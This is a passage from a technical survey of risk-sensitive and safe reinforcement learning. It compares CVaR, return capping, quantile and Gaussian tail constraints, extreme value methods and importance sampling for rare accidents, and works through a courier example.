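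Another test, at α = 0.01, was a driving task in which the agent followed an erratic car. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the driving cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the ordinary agent's rare collisions. In a task of assigning servers to user requests, it kept five servers running and added more at peak times, while the standard CVaR method kept eight running all the time. The combined method requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides. A designer who trains on real streets may only be able to choose when and where the courier drives.

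### Mixing in an ordinary policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some situations. On an empty road, a cautious driver and an ordinary driver do much the same thing. Their policy in situation s is

π = w(s) π′ + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ

where πⁿ is a policy that maximizes average return and π′ is an adjustable one. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and the weight w. A separate algorithm trains πⁿ on all stored episodes, including those the CVaR gradient discards. Because πⁿ already reaches the goal fairly often, the worst returns are no longer all the same.

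Luo and colleagues tested the mixture in a maze like Greenberg and colleagues', supplying the best average-return policy in advance. The weight on π′ was high only near the start, where the safe and short paths separate. The standard CVaR gradient learned nothing useful in this maze. In two simulated robot tasks, it left the robots close to their starting point, while the mixture learned to move away from a region with unpredictable rewards.

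The method is less suitable when the ordinary policy is wrong in the situations that matter most. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a task where a spacecraft could land on the left for a predictable reward or on the right for a higher but very noisy one, and found that the mixture converged to the ordinary policy.

### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but replace its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. Once an episode's total reaches C, further reward makes no difference. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, then any policy that maximizes the average capped return also has the best CVaR.

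For the courier at M = 50, the right cap is 8. A fast trip without an accident then counts as 8 instead of 10, so the fast route averages 8 − 0.01 × 48 = 7.52, less than the careful route's 8. The cap removes the reason to choose the fast route without increasing the penalty.

The designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap C towards the VaR of the current policy. The starting value matters because a courier that always takes the fast route has a VaR of 10, and with a cap of 10 the fast route still scores higher, 9.5 to 8. Mead and colleagues suggest starting slightly above what the agent would earn by doing nothing, and never letting the cap fall below that. If the courier's cap starts at 1, both routes reach it and only accidents make a difference, so the courier learns to be careful. But if the cap moves a fifth of the way towards the current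 VaR at each update, as in one of their mazes, it passes 8.5 after about eight updates and the fast route scores higher again, so the courier has to be taking the fast route on fewer than 96% of trips before then.

They compared the methods in a harder version of the guarded maze, with six runs each.

| Method | Took the safe path | Took the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
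| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO trained on the worst 5% of episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The result depended heavily on the minimum cap. In this maze and a simpler one, setting the cap to the theoretically correct value gave worse results than a lower value, because the agents settled on the short path before they found the safe one. In the spacecraft task, using the do-nothing value as the cap didn't work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of an ordinary policy. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

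### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is an average of VaRs. Their objective is

(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α)

Because the two terms are equal, ω changes only how the algorithm estimates the gradient, not the goal. Unlike CVaR, VaR allows a step-by-step calculation, so a critic can learn the quantiles of future return from every episode. The VaR part of the update can therefore reinforce successful episodes that the CVaR part discards.

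The quantile part brings back a normalization cap. In the simplest version of the calculation, the learning signal at level β is β − 1 if the outcome is worse than the critic's estimate and β if it is better, so shortfalls of 50 and two million give the same signal. The CVaR part still measures severity, and Luo and Delage note that ω can shrink to zero during training, which would leave the CVaR gradient to determine the updates at the end.

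Luo and Delage tested their quantile method on three tasks with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze at α = 0.1, it quickly learned the safe path. Return capping also earned high returns but didn't choose the safe path in every run. In a spacecraft task, only the quantile method nearly always landed on the predictable side. The comparison may put return capping at a disadvantage, since in the maze it used the theoretically correct cap, which had also failed in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

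Most of the hazards in these experiments were common. The guard appeared in one episode in five, and the noisy regions gave a random reward on every visit. In the driving task, the other car braked hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, or in about 4% of episodes. The remedies make better use of bad episodes that the agent has already seen, so we can infer little from these results about accidents that happen once in a million trips.

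### Entropic risk

*Entropic risk* is an alternative to CVaR that doesn't limit weights to 1/α. It scores a policy as

−(1/b) ln E[exp(−bZ)]

where b sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Each outcome's weight is proportional to exp(−bZ), so it grows exponentially with the loss. Because the weights must average 1, an outcome with probability p can't get a weight above 1/p, but that allows a weight of up to a million for a one-in-a-million accident.

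With b = 1, the courier prefers the careful route once the penalty M exceeds about 6.5. If accidents happen once in a million trips, the break-even penalty rises only to about 15.7, compared with 100,000 for CVaR at α = 0.05. Even with b = 0.01, the break-even penalty is about 990.

The exponential makes the calculation fragile. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow beyond about exp(88). With b = 1, a single accident reaches that limit when M is about 99. Programs can prevent the overflow by subtracting the largest exponent first, but one accident still determines the whole update, because at M = 50 it has about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight of an ordinary fast trip. Entropic risk also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a program divides all rewards by 100 and leaves b at 1, the courier at M = 50 switches back to the fast route.

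When accidents are rare, sampling again caps how much an accident can affect the update. If the program normalizes the weights within a batch of N episodes, no weight can exceed N. Suppose the courier takes each route half the time and b is 1. Careful trips earn less, so in a batch without an accident their average weight is 1.52 higher than that of fast trips, and the update favours the fast route by that amount. In a batch with one accident, the update favours the careful route by at most 2, however large M is. The updates therefore favour the careful route on average only if more than about 43% of batches contain an accident. With 400 trips per batch, about 87% do at an accident rate of 0.01, but only 0.02% do at a rate of one in a million.

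## Limiting the tail of a learned cost distribution

An agent that maximizes the CVaR of its return can make up for an accident with high reward, because both count toward the same total. A designer can prevent this by keeping cost separate and limiting the worst fraction of costs. The algorithm then has to predict how widely the cost could vary after each action. An ordinary critic predicts only the average, so the algorithm can use a *distributional critic*, which learns the whole distribution.

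### Two ways to represent a distribution

A categorical critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, whose weighted PID rule came up earlier, use this form for both reward and cost. The designer chooses a lowest value V_min, a highest value V_max and a number N, and the critic gives a probability to each of N evenly spaced values. Each training step works as follows:

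1. The critic predicts the distribution of future cost from the next situation.
2. The program multiplies every value by the discount factor and adds the cost that the agent has just incurred.
3. The results rarely match the listed values, so the program splits each one's probability between its two nearest neighbours on the list. It moves anything outside the range to the nearest end.
4. The program adjusts the critic's probabilities towards this target.

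The third step creates another cap. Suppose the designer leaves the penalty M in the reward and chooses a range from −100 to 100. An accident with M = 2,000,000 then counts as −100, and the critic's estimate for the fast route is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, which is more than the careful route's 8. However large M is, the courier will avoid the fast route only if the range's lower limit, V_min, is below −190.

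Widening the range puts the values in the list further apart. If accidents happen once in a million trips and M is 2,000,000, the range has to extend to about −2,000,000. With 51 values, neighbours are 40,000 apart. The careful route's certain return of 8 falls between 10 and −39,990, so the program represents it as a 0.00005 chance of −39,990 and a 0.99995 chance of 10. The average is still 8, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 drops from 8 to −30. This equals the fast route's CVaR, so a CVaR-maximizing courier no longer has a reason to prefer the careful route.

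A separate yes-or-no cost avoids both problems because it only needs a range from 0 to 1. The cap becomes a problem again if accidents differ in severity and the worst ones have costs above V_max.

A quantile critic learns the cost values at N fixed probability levels. These levels are usually the midpoints of N equal slices of probability, so the highest of 32 levels is 98.4%. As in Luo and Delage's quantile updates, the learning signal at level τ is τ when the target is higher than the estimate and τ − 1 when it is lower, so the estimate settles where a fraction τ of the targets lie below it.

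The quantile form doesn't require choosing a range of costs, but it can miss a thin tail. The fast route's accidents occupy the top 1% of outcomes, above the highest of the 32 quantiles, so all 32 settle at zero. The critic needs more than 50 quantiles to represent an accident rate of 0.01, more than 500 for a rate of 0.001, and more than 500,000 for one in a million. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) calculates the average cost as the mean of the quantiles. With 32 quantiles, that average would be zero for the fast route, whereas an ordinary critic could learn the correct value of 0.01.

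A critic can miss a rare cost even when the overall error in its learned quantiles is small. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root mean squared error of the quantiles. A critic that predicts no cost at all on the fast route is wrong by 1 at 1% of quantile levels, so δ is only 0.1. At α = 0.01, the bound is 1, and the actual error is also 1 because the true CVaR is 1 and the critic's estimate is 0.

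### What a tail limit adds

For costs, CVaR is the average of the highest fraction α of outcomes. If the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and the accident probability p is below α, that fraction contains every accident and otherwise only zeros, so the CVaR is p/α. Limiting the CVaR is then equivalent to limiting the average cost to α times that value. At α = 0.05, a CVaR limit of 0.02 is the same as a limit of 0.001 on the average. A CVaR limit of 0.001 keeps the accident rate at or below 0.00005, which allows the courier to take the fast route on one trip in 200.

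A limit on a quantile can be much worse. The 95% quantile of the fast route's cost is zero, so a courier that always takes that route meets any limit on that quantile.

A tail limit adds to a limit on the average only when severity varies. Suppose one route causes damage of 1 on 10% of trips and another causes damage of 100 on 0.1% of trips. Both average 0.1, but at α = 0.05 the CVaR is 1 for the first route and 2 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 1.5 would exclude only the second. Because costs are never negative, CVaR is at most 1/α times the average, the same cap as for returns. A designer can therefore guarantee a CVaR limit of d by limiting the average to αd, though this may be stricter than necessary.

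### Tail limits on benchmark tasks

Costs in Safety-Gymnasium vary between episodes, so tail limits could help there. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost to 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. On three navigation tasks, this average ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

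Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the algorithms had not solved even the easier problem of limiting the average cost. Only CPO on the PointGoal1 task met the limit on average but exceeded it in the worst episodes. Its average cost was 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards. One used a 32-quantile critic, with extra training on the highest-cost steps. Another adjusted the multiplier according to the CVaR at α = 0.1 of the last ten episodes, which is the cost of the worst episode. As the penalties rose, all four methods lost nearly all their reward, and on PointGoal1 the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130.

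Tail control worked on tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst original tails, several methods brought the worst 10% of episodes within the limit without losing their reward. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit on average cost, so tail control didn't require a distributional critic. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, though they don't claim to have isolated the cause. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare.

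### Assuming a bell curve

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, propose an algorithm of the same name that avoids learning the full shape of the distribution. One network predicts the average cost after each action and another predicts the variance, and the algorithm assumes a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. CVaR then has a simple formula:

CVaR_α = mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) × standard deviation

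where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. At α = 0.05, the factor in front of the standard deviation is 2.06. A Lagrange multiplier rises while this estimate exceeds the limit.

A yes-or-no accident is nothing like a bell curve. The table compares the formula with the true CVaR.

| Accident rate p | α | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
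| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.066 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.040 |

At α = 0.05, the formula is nearly right for the fast route, but only by coincidence. As accidents become rarer, the standard deviation, about √p, shrinks much more slowly than the true CVaR, p/α, so the formula overestimates the CVaR. A CVaR limit of 0.02 should allow an accident rate of 0.001, but the Gaussian formula allows only about 0.00009. The courier would then take the fast route on fewer than 1% of trips instead of 10%. If the designer makes α as small as the accident rate, the formula instead underestimates the CVaR by a factor of 25.

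The square root also changes how much each additional accident counts. At α = 0.05, the true CVaR multiplies any increase in the accident rate by 20, while the Gaussian formula multiplies it by about 100 when p is 0.0001 and by about 1,000 when p is one in a million. The Gaussian formula therefore exceeds CVaR's cap of 1/α, but only if the training data contain enough accidents to estimate the variance.

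*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used a Gaussian critic for returns and argues that a thin-tailed distribution isn't too restrictive, because a collision has a fixed penalty and losses are therefore bounded. The courier's cost is also bounded, but the formula is still wrong by factors of 10 and 25. A bound rules out extremely large losses, but it doesn't make the tail produced by a rare accident Gaussian.

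Experiments also provide evidence against the Gaussian assumption. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports two tasks in which the cost limit was 5.0 and 6.1 standard deviations above the average. The Gaussian formula underestimated the frequency of violations by factors of about 30,000 and two million. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) concede that their Gaussian version may underestimate cost and find that a quantile critic makes the agent more cautious.

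*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) combines the Gaussian formula with a trust region. It predicts how a policy update would change the average cost and the average squared cost, which together give the variance. It then derives an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR but, like CPO, drops the part that depends on how far the policy moves, so the CVaR limit holds only approximately.

In three Safety Gym tasks with α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 per step, TRC ended with a CVaR between 0.016 and 0.019, compared with 0.041 to 0.058 for CPO. WCSAC met the limit with one robot but had CVaRs of 0.067 and 0.167 with the other two. Kim and Oh calculated these figures from the mean and variance with the same Gaussian formula, so the figures don't show whether the worst episodes met the limit.

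A test on a real wheeled robot measured collisions directly. In ten trips each, TRC and WCSAC had no collisions and CPO had four, but WCSAC's reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten trips without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Limiting the tail without assuming its shape

Quantile-constrained optimization requires a chosen quantile of cost to stay below the limit. If the 99.9% quantile is below the limit, at most one episode in 1,000 exceeds it, whatever the shape of the distribution. The difficulty is estimating such a quantile. With N samples, the variance of the estimate at level τ is approximately

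τ(1 − τ) / (N f²)

where f is the density of costs at that quantile. In a thin tail f is small, so the variance is large. If the tail falls off exponentially, the 99.9% quantile needs about 53 times as many samples as the 95% quantile for the same precision.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* replaces the quantile with a bound that needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality implies that the probability of exceeding a cost ℓ is at most ε if

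μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

No bound based on only these two numbers can be tighter without further assumptions about the distribution. The factor in front of σ is 4.4 at ε = 0.05 and 31.6 at ε = 0.001. The algorithm, Canary, enforces this condition with CPO's update. To estimate σ, it tracks the cost y the agent has incurred so far in the episode, because a new cost c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc.

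For a yes-or-no accident, the condition again reduces to a limit on the average. That limit is an accident rate of exactly ε when ℓ is 1 and about a quarter of ε when ℓ is 0.5.

Canary's main advantage over CVaR is a steadier estimate. In a batch of N episodes, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate scales as 1/(εN), while that of Canary's estimate scales as 1/(fN), where f is now the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode has some cost, Canary's estimate stays stable however small ε becomes. But for the courier, f is the accident rate, so this advantage disappears.

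The table shows results from three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02 and 30 runs per method. CPO limited the average of a signal that was 1 when an episode exceeded ℓ, and CVaR-CPO used a distributional critic to limit the CVaR.

| Task | Method | Probability of exceeding ℓ | Runs that met the 0.02 limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with an energy budget | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| Ant with an energy budget | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
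| Ant with an energy budget | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| Point robot reaching goals | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| Point robot reaching goals | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Point robot reaching goals | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| Grid with icy squares | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| Grid with icy squares | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
| Grid with icy squares | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |

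Canary was the safest method on every task but earned less reward than either alternative. On the ant and point-robot tasks, no run ended with a policy that satisfied Canary's own condition, so the guarantee did not apply. These policies still usually met the 0.02 limit, because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative that even policies that narrowly failed the condition were safe enough.

### Extrapolating beyond the observed costs

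*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events worse than any in the data. Its central result concerns the amount x by which a variable exceeds a threshold. For many continuous distributions, as the threshold rises, the distribution of this excess approaches the *generalized Pareto distribution*, under which the probability of an excess of at most x is

1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

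Here σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the cost has a maximum. If ξ is close to zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is positive, very large costs remain fairly likely.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this distribution into CPO's update. Their algorithm, EVO, repeats three steps:

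1. It collects costs under the current policy and sets the threshold at their average.
2. It fits ξ and σ to the costs above the threshold, adding reweighted samples from earlier policies.
3. It calculates how far a chosen quantile of the fitted tail lies above the average, and requires the average plus this margin to stay within the limit d.

A number ν determines how far into the tail the chosen quantile lies. EVO adjusts it with the rule

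ν ← max(0, ν + η(J_C − d))

which has the same form as the update for a Lagrange multiplier. Once the average cost is below the limit, the margin shrinks, and at ν = 0 only the ordinary limit on the average remains. The designer therefore doesn't choose how rare a violation has to be.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and six runs per method. They report zero constraint violations once the policy was feasible, but their plots show average cost, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit. They also scored each method by dividing its average return by its share of episodes with violations plus a small constant, then normalizing the results. EVO scored best on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead over the runner-up was largest on PointGoal1 (0.275 against 0.192) and smallest on the half-cheetah running task (0.233 against 0.231).

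In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the fitted distribution matched the recorded costs better than a Gaussian. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which is usually far from the extreme tail, where both curves are close to 1. Gao and colleagues also prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression. The proof assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, but their method fits only the costs above a threshold. For a 95% quantile and a threshold at the median, the formulas imply that the variance is 53% lower, but only about 5% lower after correcting for the number of samples.

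The threshold is a more basic concern. It is set at the average cost, but the theorem describes what happens as the threshold becomes very high. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones, and suggest stretching the differences before fitting. For the courier, every accident exceeds the average by the same amount, so the costs above the threshold are all the same and there is no spread to fit.

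Even with a suitable threshold, estimates of rare costs are very uncertain. Suppose a courier records repair costs on 1,000 trips, 50 of them exceed the threshold, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. The cost that one trip in a million exceeds is then about 38 above the threshold. With 50 samples, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, and moving ξ down or up by two standard errors changes the estimate from 38 to about 6 or 640. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 20 samples were about enough to keep average cost below 25 on PointGoal1, but 20 samples are too few to determine a tail this far out.

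Extrapolation also assumes that the unseen events come from the same process as the observed ones. This is plausible when the cost is time spent in a hazard, because a very bad episode is a longer version of a bad one. It is much less plausible for a severe accident. Suppose 5% of the courier's trips cause scrapes with an average cost of 1, and one trip in 100,000 causes an accident with a cost of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of containing no such accident. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the scrapes would then typically assign practically zero probability to a cost of 1,000.

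Cantelli's inequality holds for any shape of distribution, but applying it requires the true mean and variance. The scrapes contribute about 0.1 to the variance and the severe accidents contribute 10, so a sample without a severe accident underestimates the variance by a factor of about 100.

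## Learning from severe events that almost never occur

A tail estimate is unreliable when the sample contains no severe accident. Policy learning has the same problem, because it also relies on sampled episodes to show which actions lead to accidents.

### Why the constraint gradient fades

Let q be the probability that an episode contains an accident under the current policy. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the episodes that contain one. The policy's parameters change an episode's probability only through the actions the agent chooses, so

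∇q = Σ P(episode) ∇log π(episode) = q × E[∇log π(episode) | accident]

The sum runs over episodes with accidents. The term ∇log π(episode), which also appears in the CVaR policy gradient, is called the *score*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this identity turns the gradient of a probability into an average over samples, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of how collisions happen.

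The constraint gradient is therefore the accident rate times the average score in episodes with accidents. If accidents become ten times rarer but result from the same choices, the gradient becomes a tenth as long.

As accidents become rarer, the noise shrinks more slowly than the signal. In a batch of N episodes, the algorithm adds up the scores of the episodes with accidents and divides by N. If those scores are all about the same, the estimate is proportional to the number of accidents in the batch. With an accident probability of q per episode, that number averages qN and has a standard deviation of about √(qN), so the ratio of noise to signal is about 1/√(qN).

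| Accident rate | Episodes per batch | Batches without an accident | Noise divided by signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 98% | 7.1 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 16 |

The signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the expected number of accidents, so discarding ordinary episodes, as CVaR training does, doesn't improve it. The estimate is still correct on average, and a small learning rate can smooth out the noise over many batches. But if accidents occur in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, it takes 200 batches of 20 episodes to reduce the noise to half the signal, and the policy would have to stay almost the same throughout.

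### What happens between accidents

Suppose the courier is at its limit. It takes the fast route on 10% of trips, λ is 200, and each batch contains 20 trips. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of taking the fast route, and there is no cost critic. In a batch without an accident, the estimated constraint gradient is zero, so only the reward affects the policy, whatever the value of λ. The reward gradient averages 0.18 towards the fast route. In a batch with one accident, the cost contributes 200 × 0.9/20 = 9 away from the fast route. About one batch in 50 contains an accident, so the two effects balance on average.

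The courier can still drift far towards fast trips before the next accident. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 accident-free batches raise the share of fast trips from 10% to about 30%. A run that long without an accident occurs roughly one time in six, even though accidents become more likely as the share rises. With η = 1,000, λ falls by 1 in each of those batches and ends at 150. The penalty for the next accident is therefore weaker, and the update lowers the share only to about 20%.

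A larger λ doesn't make the estimate clearer, because it multiplies the noise as well as the signal. At λ = 200, the cost part of the update has an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. For the one-in-a-million accident with a limit of one in ten million, where λ* is 2,000,000, the average is still 0.18 but the standard deviation is about 127. Half a million batches each push the courier towards the fast route by 0.18, and then a single batch pushes it back by 90,000. Capping the gradient's length would again remove almost all of that correction.

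A cost critic can provide a training signal between accidents, but only if it has learned which actions are risky. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample with a cost limit of zero. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's training data never included the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe one. The algorithm updates the multiplier with real costs, so the multiplier grows without limit, but this doesn't change the agent's choice because the predicted costs it multiplies are equal.

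Critics trained on episodes with costs can also underestimate those costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared critics' estimates with the actual costs of 1,000 episodes. In their plots, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training under both CPO and the PID version of the Lagrangian method. Their explanation is that an algorithm that looks for the lowest estimated cost tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated by chance. This comparison would be difficult at the courier's limit, where 1,000 episodes contain one accident on average.

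### Forgetting a hazard

An agent that has learned to avoid an accident stops collecting examples of it. As training continues, other changes to the network can undo what the agent learned about the accident. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of earlier learning, not the severity of the accident.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied human intervention to prevent catastrophes in three Atari games. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, blocked catastrophic actions and penalized the agent for attempting them. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. For comparison, they also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them.

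The penalty in Pong was larger than the most reward an agent could collect in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The unblocked agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle above zero. (In Space Invaders, the software clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so Saunders and colleagues could not make the penalty that large.)

To find out why, they measured how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game.

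| How the agent chose its actions | Was it still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, according to its policy | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action did not reduce the rate of catastrophic attempts, so random choices probably did not cause them. Turning off learning did reduce the rate, which suggests that changes in the network were responsible. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Because this probability varied so much, the rate measured after learning is turned off may depend on when training stopped, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the variation. The detailed test also covers only one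 game.

A positive cost limit provides some protection against forgetting, because a courier at its limit has an accident about once in 1,000 trips and learns about the danger again. A courier that never takes the fast route doesn't get this feedback, so if its network drifts, it has to have more accidents to relearn the danger.

### Failures that ordinary sampling misses

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how rare a trained agent's remaining failures can be. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes each. Of five trained agents, the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 episodes from random starting postures to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall, more than it was trained on.

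They found failures faster by training a network to predict, from the starting conditions alone, whether the agent would fail. The final agent failed too rarely for the network to learn from its episodes alone, so they used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoids. In a driving simulator, it took 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

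Random testing gave no basis for choosing the most reliable agent, because 36 of the 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training never failed during the evaluation. Selecting an agent using estimates from the risk predictor gave one that was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in completely new ways. For example, an early courier might mostly hit parked cars because it steers badly, while a skilled one might have accidents only when a traffic light fails. A predictor trained on the early crashes would then direct the search to narrow streets rather than to failed traffic lights.

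Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this shortage of informative data is a root cause of the safety problems of self-driving cars. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive about 100 million miles to record one fatal accident. They distinguish the curse of rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed grows rapidly as a problem involves more variables, and self-driving cars face both.

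Liu and Feng argue that ordinary episodes contribute nothing to the safety gradient on average but can still add noise. They prove that dropping these episodes leaves the gradient estimate correct. If individual gradients are equally large in ordinary and critical episodes, which they consider plausible early in training, dropping the ordinary ones also reduces the variance at least in proportion to the share of critical episodes. When one episode in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. This assumption doesn't hold for the courier without a cost critic, because an ordinary trip then contributes exactly zero to the constraint gradient and adds no noise. Dropping ordinary trips helps when an inaccurate critic assigns them random cost advantages.

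### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

If a simulator lets the designer choose the conditions of each episode, the courier can practise more often where accidents happen. *Importance sampling* then corrects for the extra practice with weights, like the correction factors in Greenberg and colleagues' method:

weight = ordinary probability of the conditions / probability with which the program samples them

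Suppose all the accidents on the fast route happen on icy mornings, which make up 2% of mornings, and half of the fast trips on ice end in an accident. The courier can't see the ice when it chooses a route. If the simulator makes half of all mornings icy, a courier that takes the fast route on 10% of trips has an accident in 2.5% of simulated trips instead of 0.1%. A batch of 20 trips then has a 40% chance of containing at least one accident, and the noise in the constraint gradient falls from 7 times the signal to 1.4 times.

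Each accident on ice gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the program leaves out the weights, the measured accident rate is 25 times too high, and the multiplier rises until the courier takes the fast route on only 0.4% of trips.

Uesato and colleagues show that, for estimating the failure rate, the best probability of sampling a condition is proportional to its ordinary probability times the square root of its risk. A condition with 100 times the risk of another should therefore appear 10 times as often relative to its ordinary frequency. For the humanoids, their estimator needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. In the driving task, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

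These gains depend on knowing which conditions cause accidents. If the simulator never samples one of those conditions, no weight can correct for the omission. If it samples one too rarely, the few accidents it does produce get very large weights. For example, if 98% of real mornings are dry but 99.9% of simulated mornings are icy, an unexpected accident on a dry morning gets a weight of 0.98/0.001 = 980. Most batches contain no such accident, and a batch that contains one counts it 980 times.

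*Defensive importance sampling* avoids such extreme weights by drawing part of every batch from the ordinary conditions. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler draws 20% of each batch this way, so no weight can exceed 5. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) applies the technique to policy gradients that reuse data from earlier policies, where it bounds the variance of the weights without further assumptions.

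Changing the agent's own behaviour to produce more accidents is harder, because the weight is then a product over all the decisions in an episode. If a different policy makes each of 1,000 decisions 1% less probable than the courier's policy does, the weight is about 23,000. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the variance of such weights can easily become infinite, even for simple policies with a bell-shaped distribution over actions. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) presents a method that learns which data-collecting policy gives the least noisy gradient. For a rare cost, that policy would seek out accidents, so it is suitable only for simulation.

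An adversary can choose the dangerous conditions or actions automatically. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving agent against an adversary that tries to cause collisions. The adversary can interfere only a limited amount, so it has to concentrate on the few critical moments. The driving agent learns to balance safety against driving efficiency. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues remove uncritical states from the training data and use the result to test vehicles among adversarial traffic. They report that this makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient.

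Weights are still a problem when training uses an adversary. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), they can collapse to zero or become very large when the worst-case policy differs greatly from the agent's own. The paper's method strengthens the adversary gradually, calculates weights over short stretches of an episode, and, in one version, truncates large weights. Truncation stabilizes training but caps the weights again. With a maximum weight of 5, the accident on the dry morning counts 5 times instead of 980, so the program underestimates how often such accidents happen.

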